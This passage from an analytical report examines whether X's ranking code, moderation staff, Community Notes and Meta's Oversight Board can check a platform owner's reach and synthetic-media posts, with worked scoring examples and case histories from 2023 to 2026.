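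Even if X released its complete, current code, outsiders could not confirm that it was the code X runs. Bekavac and Mayer describe no rule that singles out Musk's account. That is mildly reassuring, but they could not see the parts of the system where such a rule would most naturally be.

### Paid badges and Grok's labels

An owner can also gain from a rule that never mentions him. X sells its blue checkmark as part of a subscription, and the 2023 code openly boosted the posts of people who had one. Any owner with a checkmark would have shared in the boost. Those multipliers are gone from the 2025 feed, but the author's checkmark is still one of the inputs to the ranking model. The code does not show whether it raises or lowers a post's score, or by how much. A separate service, which X still uses for push notifications, puts subscribers' posts first by default. (The European Commission has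 fined X partly over the checkmark, but for misleading users about who is verified, not for its effect on reach.)

Grok's role in the feed is newer. When X turns on the relevant setting, the system attaches 13 Grok annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, violent, low quality or "slop". The filters use some of these annotations, and the ranking model uses some. X has not published the prompts or defined the labels, so outsiders cannot tell what gets a post marked as low quality. No one can rely on reproducing the labels either, because a language model may give a different answer the second time.

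One annotation records whether a post leans left, right or neither. X's engineers wrote in the code that they use it only for metrics and that it does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But with logging turned on, X can count how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user receives. The owner would then know the political balance of the feed far more precisely than any outside researcher, and he would control the settings that could change it.

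### The code X released in 2026

The audit covers the 2025 code, and X has since published a newer system. According to PPC Land (2026), X released the code for a new For You algorithm on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to do so again every four weeks. In July he promised to open-source X's whole codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

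X's release on 13 August was a real improvement on earlier ones, which had mostly contained a demonstration version. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that X added the working weights, the filtering code and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix, now its main ranking model. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that people can run some of these systems outside the company.

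With the weights public, it is possible to work out a score properly. A predicted like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 5 and a copied link for 20. A predicted report counts for minus 234. Suppose the model gives one viewer a 10 percent chance of liking a post, 2 percent of replying, 1 percent of reposting, 0.1 percent of copying the link and 0.005 percent of reporting it. The score is then:

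(0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.02) + (1 × 0.01) + (20 × 0.001) − (234 × 0.00005) ≈ 0.168

If the viewer does not follow the author, X multiplies this score by 0.75, which leaves about 0.126. More than half of the original score comes from the small chance of a reply. Doubling that chance would add 0.10, while doubling the chance of a like would add 0.05.

These weights are the same for everyone, but they favor people who, like Musk, are very good at starting arguments. In 2023, Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 62 percent of the political posts in algorithmic feeds expressing anger, compared with 52 percent in chronological feeds. Bonk (2026) reported a related finding this August in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. An owner who chose the weights to favor his own posts could defend each one as a neutral rule about engagement,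 and it would be very hard to prove otherwise.

The release also shows that X can adjust reach according to who wrote a post. To help newcomers, one mechanism lifts recent posts by authors with few followers, up to a limit of 1,000, towards roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. It would take only a small change to lift posts by a chosen list of authors instead. However, the adjustments Antipov describes apply to types of author and post, and none is for a named person.

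The new code fills some gaps in the 2025 release, most obviously by including the missing weights. It does not show whether X favours Musk today. X can change a weight the day after publishing it, and some settings vary between groups of users in experiments. The version that outsiders can run uses synthetic data and smaller configurations, so its predictions about Musk's posts will not match the live model's.

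Someone would have to compare the published code with the system X is running. Musk said in July that X would invite outside reviewers to do this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). This would be the most useful thing X could do, provided the reviewers could arrive unannounced and return later. A single visit on an agreed date would show only that X was not favouring Musk on that date. X also let some researchers see the August code before its release, but Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that X did not name them.

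### Who can check the owner's reach

A platform's political tilt doesn't reliably show whether its owner has interfered. Twitter's researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied, in work published before Musk bought the company. Another team used dummy accounts during the 2024 election and found that new users' default feeds leaned right. Musk may have increased the tilt, or he may have inherited it and left it alone, since an owner who likes a system's results has little reason to look for faults in it.

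Outside researchers can start this kind of work without Musk's permission, but X controls most of the data they need. Both February 2023 studies took posts directly from Twitter's data service for developers. Gravino and colleagues warned that the company's later changes to research access made similar studies harder. When Twitter first published its code, in March 2023, Sol Messing called it highly redacted and incomplete, and asked whether it was a distraction from the closing of that service. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers another way to request data that does not depend on Musk's goodwill.

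Browser extensions and dummy accounts still work without X's help, but they show only what a sample of users saw. X is testing a new tool, "Under the Hood", with some users. It summarizes the labels that may have limited a user's own visibility but doesn't let them look up anyone else's, so other people can't use it to check Musk's account.

Ordinary users can reduce the owner's reach a little by blocking or muting him, which removes him from their own feeds. They have little influence over other people's feeds because, as X's engineers explain in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to users who behave similarly. X also ignores such reactions for ranking unless the person saw the post in their home feed, so an organized campaign of reports has little effect. This sensibly protects accounts, including the owner's, from mobs.

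## Moderation staff, labels and crowd-written notes as checks on the owner

Musk has so many followers that his posts would reach a huge audience even without a boost from the feed. X's moderation staff and labeling software could still label, restrict or remove a post of his, and the volunteers who write Community Notes could add a correction. Musk has far more direct control over the staff and the software than over the volunteers.

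### Moderation staff after October 2022

In January 2021, before Musk bought Twitter, its staff enforced the rules against a sitting president. The company suspended President Trump's account because of the risk that he would incite more violence after the attack on the US Capitol. Trump could not fire the people who made that decision.

Musk had that power from the day he took over. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh timeline, shows how quickly he used it. In October 2022 he fired Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal, policy and safety. In November, days before the midterm elections, the company cut 15 percent of its trust and safety team, which enforces the content rules. Yoel Roth, who led the team, resigned the same month. His successor, Ella Irwin, resigned in June 2023, while Musk was publicly overruling a decision to restrict a documentary about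 gender. That September X cut half of its election integrity team, including its leaders.

These cuts don't prove that Musk was removing people who might police him. Business Insider reported in April 2023 that Twitter had fired 80 percent of its staff. The trust and safety team lost about a third, according to CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025). It may therefore have been cut less than the company as a whole, though the people who stayed had seen their managers leave.

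Twitter also dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer group of about 100 civil rights organizations and other bodies that had advised the company since 2016. It did so by email in December 2022, shortly before a scheduled meeting. The council could only give advice, so it could not have labeled Musk's posts, but its members did not work for him and could have objected with some inside knowledge. In October 2022, Musk had announced a new content moderation council and promised not to reinstate any accounts until it met, but he lifted the ban on Trump in November without it.

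Employees have had little encouragement to confront Musk since. Platformer reported in February 2023 that he fired an engineer who suggested that his view counts were falling because the public was losing interest in him. The engineer was not trying to enforce a rule. But staff could act quickly when Musk was the injured party. In December 2022 the company suspended several journalists for allegedly publishing private information about him.

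Musk can reverse any label and fire whoever applied it, so an employee's main alternative is to resign and talk to reporters. In June 2023 a former head of trust and safety called the program under Musk "nonexistent". But former employees can no longer label posts. Most employees will probably do nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether they kept silent despite objections or honestly judged the post to be satire.

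### Exemptions for politicians

Some platforms' rules also give staff a reason not to act against powerful people. States United's *Social Media Policies*, a comparison of platform rules by a US group that works on elections, describes how Meta used to exempt politicians from its fact-checking program. Meta can also leave up a post that breaks its rules if it decides that "the public interest outweighs the risk of harm". Meta avoided questions about whether politicians could post AI-generated media without a warning.

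Such exemptions are defensible because a politician's lies in a speech are useful information for voters, and few people want a company to decide which speeches they may hear. The argument is weaker for deepfakes, which show other people saying things they never said, and weaker still as a reason not to label posts, because labeled posts stay up. But staff could easily stretch an exemption like Meta's, or X's public interest exception, to cover the owner.

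Crowd-written notes can get around the exemption of politicians from fact-checking. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checkers with a system modeled on X's, and it did not explicitly carry the exemption over. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that notes appeared on politicians' posts in the 2026 midterms, although some were not fact checks.

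### How labels work, and who can switch them off

A platform can learn that a post contains synthetic media in three main ways. The user can disclose it, usually by ticking a box. The tool that made the file can record the file's origin in its metadata, as the industry's Content Credentials standard provides, and the platform can read that record at upload. Or the platform can run detection software that estimates from the image or sound itself whether AI made it.

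Disclosure depends on the poster's honesty. Metadata helps only if the tool that made the media wrote it and nobody removed it, which someone can do by recording the screen. Detection does not depend on the poster's cooperation, but it can flag real media as synthetic and miss media that is synthetic.

A label attached to a post may not follow the video when someone else shares it. When Musk shared the Harris video, Kohls's parody label stayed on Kohls's post. A watermark in the picture, or metadata that X read automatically, could have followed the video to Musk's account.

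Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content, and most of the platforms focused on disclosure and on content that already broke other rules. Gao and colleagues concluded that platforms largely set the terms because few laws cover the subject. China is the main exception, with national rules that require labels on all AI-generated content online.

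A platform's owner can change the terms that the platform sets. According to Pitt Cyber's timeline, Twitter removed all of its labels on state-controlled media in April 2023. States United found that the features Twitter had built to counter misinformation before the 2022 midterms no longer existed, including "prebunks", which warned users about false claims in advance. Neither change was about Musk's own posts, but both show that the company can withdraw a whole class of label without anyone else's approval.

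### X's rule on AI war videos

On 3 March 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced the platform's first requirement to disclose AI-generated content. X will suspend creators from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosure, and permanently if they do it again. X finds violations through Community Notes or metadata from AI tools, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). X already watermarked images and videos made with its chatbot, Grok, and was testing an option for users to label any post as synthetic.

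The rule covers only people whom X pays. An account outside the program can post a fake battle video without disclosing it and not risk this penalty, although X's broader authenticity policy still applies. The rule is also limited to videos of armed conflict. The Harris video was not about armed conflict, and Musk's picture of Harris in a communist uniform and the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong were still images. If Trump had posted his picture of burning warships on X, the rule would not have covered it either, because it was not a video.

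The penalty is also purely financial. eWEEK's *X Suspends Creators for Unlabeled AI War Content* (2026) pointed out that X did not ban the videos or promise to remove them. Losing a share of advertising revenue might deter a creator who fakes battles for money, but it could hardly deter Musk, who controls the company that pays it.

The rule is nearly useless as a check on the owner, but there were sensible reasons for its narrow scope. Fake battle scenes from the war with Iran had flooded users' feeds, and payments to creators reward the most dramatic clips. X was trying to remove that incentive quickly, and a ban on all undisclosed AI content would have been much harder to enforce.

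### How Community Notes scores a correction

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026.

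The scoring system turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean measures how favorable ratings are in general, and the rater term measures how generous a particular person's ratings are. The viewpoint numbers reflect the tendency of some people to like the same notes, which in practice largely follows politics. The software calculates these numbers from past ratings, without asking contributors how they vote. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for everything else.

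For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 (right-leaning) or −1 (left-leaning).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters | 90, all of whom find it helpful | 10, of whom 8 find it helpful |
| Left-leaning raters | 10, none of whom finds it helpful | 10, of whom 8 find it helpful |
| Share who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
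| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For Note A, the formula has to give 1 for right-leaning raters and 0 for left-leaning ones:

0.2 + note term + viewpoint = 1
0.2 + note term − viewpoint = 0

Adding the two lines for Note A gives a note term of 0.3, which makes the viewpoint 0.5. For Note B both lines equal 0.8, so the note term is 0.6 and the viewpoint is zero. Note A is more popular and has five times as many ratings, but the formula counts much of its support as political. Its note term would still be 0.3 with nine hundred supporters and a hundred opponents, or with fifty of each.

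X's main scorer requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. Note A fails on both counts. But Note B passes only narrowly, because X also penalizes high note terms. The effect is roughly as if every note started with nine ratings of zero. With 20 ratings, Note B's score falls to

0.6 × 20 ÷ (20 + 9) ≈ 0.41

A note with the same level of agreement but only ten ratings would score about 0.32, and X would not show it. This guards against a few friends pushing a note through, but it delays good notes. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undisplayed notes that had met every requirement except the score. A third had good enough ratings but too few. Among the older notes in that group, 44 percent received no more ratings from qualified contributors after their first day.

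X has made two large changes since 2025 that are relevant to this delay. In November 2025 it added another scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, which can approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has considered them. Its threshold, 0.51, is on a different scale from the main model's. X also lets outside developers run AI systems that write notes. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and 13.9 percent of the notes X displayed. X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes, compared with 8.9 percent of human ones.

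An AI note writer has no job at X to lose, so it could in principle propose a correction to every misleading post Musk makes. But people still rate the notes, and notes that reached a verdict took about six hours whether a person or an AI wrote them. X has also not published its criteria for admitting AI writers, so outsiders cannot know whether it would admit one that focused on Musk.

### The record on Musk's posts

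The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that X had sued over its earlier research, found 50 posts by Musk from January to July 2024 that made election claims fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Engadget's *Anti-hate group says Elon Musk continues to peddle election falsehoods on X* reported that none had a crowd-written note. The group's later count was at least 87 posts with 2 billion views, and still no notes, according to a summary hosted by the Social Science Research Council. X responded that notes were more effective than traditional warning labels at helping people identify misleading content, Cyprus Mail (2024) reported.

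None of the 87 posts carried a note, which is a poor result even for a system that rejects most notes. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 91 percent of X posts with at least one proposed note never show one. At that rate, about eight of the 87 would have carried a note if all had attracted a proposal. But some may have attracted none, and the Center selected posts about elections, where raters are least likely to agree. These two factors could explain the result without any interference from Musk.

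Notes have also appeared on Musk's posts. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined nearly 800 of his posts and reposts from 16 to 23 February 2025. CJR reported that at least five had received a note, but only two of those notes were still visible when it published its article on 27 February. One of the missing notes had corrected Musk's complaint that Ukraine's president was canceling elections. It said the country's constitution does not allow elections under martial law.

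*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed notes up to July 2024 and found that 30.2 percent of those X displayed later disappeared as more ratings came in. If each of Musk's five notes had that chance of disappearing, three or more would disappear about one time in six, so the Tow Center's count is weak evidence of special treatment.

Ordinary users can also get a note removed. In a separate investigation, CJR described a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel owner's posts as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. A platform owner who complained publicly about a note could have the same effect without changing any code.

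The clearest recent case came in June 2026, during the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The claim was false. The Associated Press feed had added the candidates' votes in two steps, a minute apart. Musk boosted accounts making the claim and wrote, "They're not even trying hard to hide the fraud anymore." *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined 60 proposed notes on 29 of the posts, which had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but X showed none of the 60.

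These notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed along party lines, even though Trump's US attorney in Los Angeles had said the claim was false. DiResta describes this kind of disagreement as a veto. As the example above shows, if one side solidly rejects a note, more support from the other side cannot get it through. X's filters count one-sided support against a note. X's AI tool for drafting notes also made things worse at first, because it confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking whether the claim behind it was true.

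The pattern continued in the midterms. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that 93.1 percent of sampled posts with false midterm claims had no note and only 13 had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reported that Musk had promoted four of the unflagged claims.

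Most of this evidence concerns false statements, and notes may do better against synthetic media. DiResta thinks they work very well on AI-generated images and other fakes that no political faction has a reason to defend. Two people who disagree about Harris can still agree that a computer generated her voice. But both may think an obvious joke doesn't need a note. In Purnell's data, raters' most common complaint about AI-written notes was that they were unnecessary. A note on the Harris video would have had to overcome that objection as well as political disagreement, and none appeared.

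### How late the notes arrive

Estimates of the delay vary mainly because researchers measure it from different starting points. Laprevotte puts the average gap between a post and its note at 26 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) counts only from when someone wrote the note, and reports a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7. The means are much higher because some notes take days.

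Writing a note often takes longer than rating it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 health notes, found a median of 10.4 hours from a misleading post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours for the rating. AI writers could shorten the first stage, but they cannot rate the notes.

A note that arrives after 26 hours has missed more than half of the feed's 48-hour window, usually including the busiest part. The 2025 review found that only 13.5 percent of helpful notes were in place by the time a post had received half of its engagement. A post by Musk could therefore get tens of millions of views before a correction appears.

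Coverage is not improving either. In data running to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4 percent of notes had earned helpful status and 87.1 percent still needed more ratings. The share rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. Many of the other notes were good but too few people rated them, so the low rate does not mean that most were wrong or badly written.

### Whether notes can check the owner

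Community Notes does well on the first of the four tests because contributors can propose corrections to Musk's posts without his consent, and have done so. It does fairly well on the second because contributors can see the post and cite public evidence, although they cannot see internal records that might show whether Musk knew a video was fake.

Crowd-written notes cannot remove a post or penalize its author. But studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent, and that people trust them more than warnings without an explanation. Their main weakness is that few notes appear on political posts, and they appear late.

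After notes contradicted him on Ukraine, Musk wrote on 20 February 2025 that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it (Engadget, *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X*, 2025). He offered no evidence, and until then he had mostly praised the system. When a note corrected his claim that the Biden administration had left two astronauts in space for political reasons, he called the note false. Another note then appeared under his reply, stating that X was not supposed to choose which notes were shown. Both notes later disappeared.

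Community Notes was still running in the autumn of 2026. Since Musk's complaint, the largest change to its scoring has made it easier for some notes to appear. Laprevotte rebuilt the main scorer, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues reran X's published version. Neither team describes an exemption for Musk's account. This is evidence in the system's favor because X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code, so researchers can recalculate a note's score and compare it with the status X gave it. If X quietly changed the formula to protect Musk, someone would probably notice the mismatch.

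However, public ratings don't fully show how X's recommender system affects which notes pass. People mostly rate notes on posts they have seen, and the recommender determines who sees them. If it shows Musk's posts mainly to people who like him, a note may never reach enough critics and admirers to pass, even if X scores it exactly as published. Musk could also change who qualifies as a contributor or which sources count as reliable, or stop publishing the data. Outsiders can suggest changes to X's public code, but X decides which ones to adopt. The system therefore meets the fourth test only as long as Musk allows it to.

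Community Notes may lose influence even if Musk does not interfere with it. Many users now ask Grok whether a post is true and get an answer within seconds. Indicator reported that researchers found declines in the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch, although it is not certain that Grok caused them. If users keep switching, corrections on X will depend less on volunteers whom Musk cannot fire and more on an AI system that his company runs.

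## Oversight boards created by the company

In October 2022 Musk promised a content moderation council, then restored Trump's account without one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had a working council since 2020. It pays for an Oversight Board whose members it cannot fire, and has promised to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board mostly hears disputes between Meta and ordinary users, so nobody has tested whether it could restrain Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes.

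### How the Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the Board says the decision came from an acknowledgement inside the company that groups of executives should not make such important choices alone.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust rather than paying its members directly. It put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. When the Board announced the second sum, it said that the contributions are irrevocable and that the trust can spend them only on running the Board.

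Under the Board's charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and chose the other original members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the Board has selected candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them for three-year terms. Meta bars its employees, their spouses, former employees and majority stakeholders from membership. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their votes. The Oversight Board (2026) reported that it had 20 members in July.

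Users can appeal to the Oversight Board when Meta removes their post or leaves up a post they reported, and Meta can refer cases itself. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals. The Board chooses which few cases to hear. A five-member panel decides each one, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board can also issue a rapid ruling in urgent situations, or a short one when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case.

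All of these rulings bind Meta, but each covers only the post in question. The Board can only recommend that Meta change a rule, hire more reviewers or improve its software. Meta must respond to recommendations within 60 days but can refuse them. Meta can also ask the Board for advice on a policy, and that advice isn't binding either.

### The money in 2026

The trust protects money that Meta has already paid but does not oblige Meta to pay more. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut its funding significantly, signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told board members that the money might end after 2028. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases.

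On 28 May the Board announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, added that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. He did not say how much Meta had promised, but Reuters put the sum at $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The two figures are not directly comparable because the new money adds to an earlier payment for 2028, but the Board will probably have less to spend.

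The Board cannot easily find another funder. It has tried to offer its services to AI companies, but that would require changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved forward with, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Tolomia put Meta's total payments so far at more than $280 million, for roughly five years of work and more than 200 binding rulings.

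### Cases on synthetic media

The Board's first major ruling on manipulated media, in February 2024, concerned a video of President Biden. The original showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, and someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to be groping her. Meta left the video up, and the Board agreed that the rules allowed it, because Meta's policy covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they had not said. This video misrepresented Biden's actions, and its maker had not used AI.

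The Board called the policy incoherent. It advised Meta to cover actions as well as speech, regardless of the tool used, and to label most manipulated media instead of removing it. The binding part of the decision changed nothing, but Meta largely accepted the nonbinding advice that April and rewrote its rule.

The Board's second big case tested the new labels. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page run from the Philippines and posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The overlaid text began "Live now", and the post got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta's software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it.

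The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes the three labels that Meta could have used:

| Label | When it applies | How it gets onto a post |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | The file carries standard AI markers, or the poster discloses that AI made it | Automatically for still images. For video and audio, the poster must disclose or Meta's policy team must step in |
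| High Risk | Altered media creates a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public on an important matter | Only by Meta's policy team, after someone escalates the post |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI made or altered the media | Only by Meta's policy team, after someone escalates the post |

None of these labels reduces a post's reach. People who try to share a labeled post may see a pop-up, which might discourage some of them from sharing it.

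Meta's policy team looked at the Haifa video only after the Board took the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter. The Board disagreed and ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have labeled the video "High Risk AI". Removal would have required a risk of imminent physical harm or violence, which the Board did not find. Some members thought a label was not enough and wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts or stop recommending them.

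By then the video was gone. The Board had asked Meta about the accounts behind the page, and Meta had investigated and disabled three of them, which took down the page and the post. The Board's questions had more effect than its ruling, which came about nine months after the post, too late to help anyone who saw the video during the 12-day war.

The Board also made seven recommendations. It asked Meta to write a separate rule for AI-generated content, publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI use, and apply the high-risk labels much more often. It also asked Meta to build better detection tools, put watermarks and origin data on everything its AI tools produce, and show users that data whenever it exists. Finally, it asked Meta to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis itself, without waiting for outside partners to flag it.

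Meta had 60 days to answer. Six months later the Board was still calling Meta's protections against deepfakes inadequate, as MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) reported in September. Two more rulings that month went against Meta. In the first, the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which a British Labour politician appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape, but as hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The second concerned an AI video of a woman campaigner. *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) reports Meta's argument that its harassment rule did not protect people from fabrications of their actions.

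When the main problem is deception, the Board usually asks for a label. It took that approach when it let Meta leave up a doctored video of a protest supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. A video like Musk's fake Harris ad, which was neither hateful nor likely to get anyone hurt, would probably have received at most a label, with no change to its reach.

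### The Magyar case

The third political case never reached a ruling. In November 2025 a Hungarian political page on Facebook posted an eight-second video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader. He appeared to rage about robocalls, the automated phone calls Hungarian parties use in campaigns. The video had more than 100,000 views and 3,000 reactions, nearly half of them laughing. Over the next three weeks 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated review found no violation.

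Meta later defended that decision to the Board. It thought the video was probably a joke, and said it would not have merited a label because it appeared "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the April 2026 election five months later. By the same reasoning, the fake Harris ad, which appeared about three months before an election, might also have been too early to merit a label. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, EFCSN (2026), also objected to Meta's standard, telling the Board that Meta should label media whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

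The Board announced the case on 23 April 2026, after Magyar's party had won the election. It dropped the case on 12 May because the user who posted the video had deleted it, so the Board could no longer review it or order Meta to restore it (update to *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026). By then, a panel had begun deliberating and the deadline for public comments had passed five days earlier. The Board said it would consider the comments in later cases.

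The Haifa video also disappeared during the Board's review, but Meta had removed that one, and the Board still ruled. So Meta cannot end a case by reversing its decision, but a user can end one by deleting the post. Letting users do this is reasonable for ordinary people, who may regret what they posted, but it would also let a platform owner stop a case about his own post any time before the ruling.

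### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with crowd-written notes. He said the existing system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". According to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Meta gave no examples of overreach and no data on error rates. Meta also dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property", and said it would stop scanning for less severe violations.

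Ending fact-checks in the United States weakened Meta's controls on synthetic media in particular. Meta can reduce the distribution of a post that a fact-checker rates false. Its own labels do not reduce distribution, and Meta said that crowd-written notes would not either. American users therefore lost the main check that made deceptive media less visible when it fell short of the standard for removal.

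The Board could not stop Meta's policy changes because its binding power covers only individual posts. It responded through cases it already had. Carozza told Engadget that the Board was working on the rewritten hate speech rules (*The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*). In April, the Board published a group of rulings with 17 recommendations related to the overhaul. It also complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", with no public sign of a human rights review, according to TheWrap.

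Meta consulted the Board on whether to use crowd-written notes in other countries. The Board was critical. It saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks, according to a German news report, *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026). CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026) summarized the evidence as suggesting that notes are not an effective substitute for fact-checkers. In September Meta still planned to test notes in 16 Latin American countries. This is more cautious than an immediate worldwide launch, and the Board may deserve some credit for that, but it had no influence on the original decision in the United States.

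### How many recommendations Meta carries out

Most of the Board's influence comes through its recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). MediaPost reported that Meta had implemented about 75 percent of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025.

An appendix to the same report by Meta shows the status of 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025:

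| Type | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed 24 percent of these. This is consistent with the 75 percent figure because the list seems to leave out most of the recommendations Meta finished in earlier years. Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only one in seven of those asking for a policy change. Some of the policy recommendations were probably recent, but it is also easier for a company to explain a rule than to change it.

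Meta compiles this list itself, and the Board decides in advance what would count as success. For one of the Haifa recommendations, the Board's test was whether Meta reported how many high-risk labels it had applied in 2026. That is easy to check, but Meta could pass with a low number if it had also created new ways to escalate posts for labeling.

After the Board's advice, Meta became more specific in telling users when it had removed a post because of a government report, and notification rates rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. But one of the Board's most important recommendations for elections is still unfulfilled. After failures in Brazil in October 2022, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta reports how many ads it stores or accounts it removes, but still has no public measure of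 whether its enforcement works.

### A post by Mark Zuckerberg

Suppose Zuckerberg posted an unlabeled deepfake of a senator on Facebook a week before an election. The procedure of Meta's Oversight Board has no exception for him. Any user could report the post and, if it was still up after Meta's internal process was exhausted, appeal to the Board. The Board could take the case without asking Zuckerberg, and Meta has promised to carry out the ruling.

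Most of the Board's evidence would then have to come from people who work for Zuckerberg. Meta answered every question in the Haifa case, but it has been less open about powerful users. In September 2021 it asked the Board for advice on cross-check, a system that gives some prominent accounts extra review before Meta penalizes them (Meta, 2021). The next month the Board complained that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about the system, and in 2022 it concluded that cross-check seemed designed mainly to serve business interests.

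The process would also be slow. The Board can issue an urgent ruling within 30 days, and in principle within 48 hours, but even 48 hours is a long time for a post from someone with a huge following. An ordinary case would end months after the election. If the ruling threatened to embarrass him, Zuckerberg could delete the post and the case would end as the Magyar case did. The post would at least be gone, but the public would get no finding that he had broken the rule.

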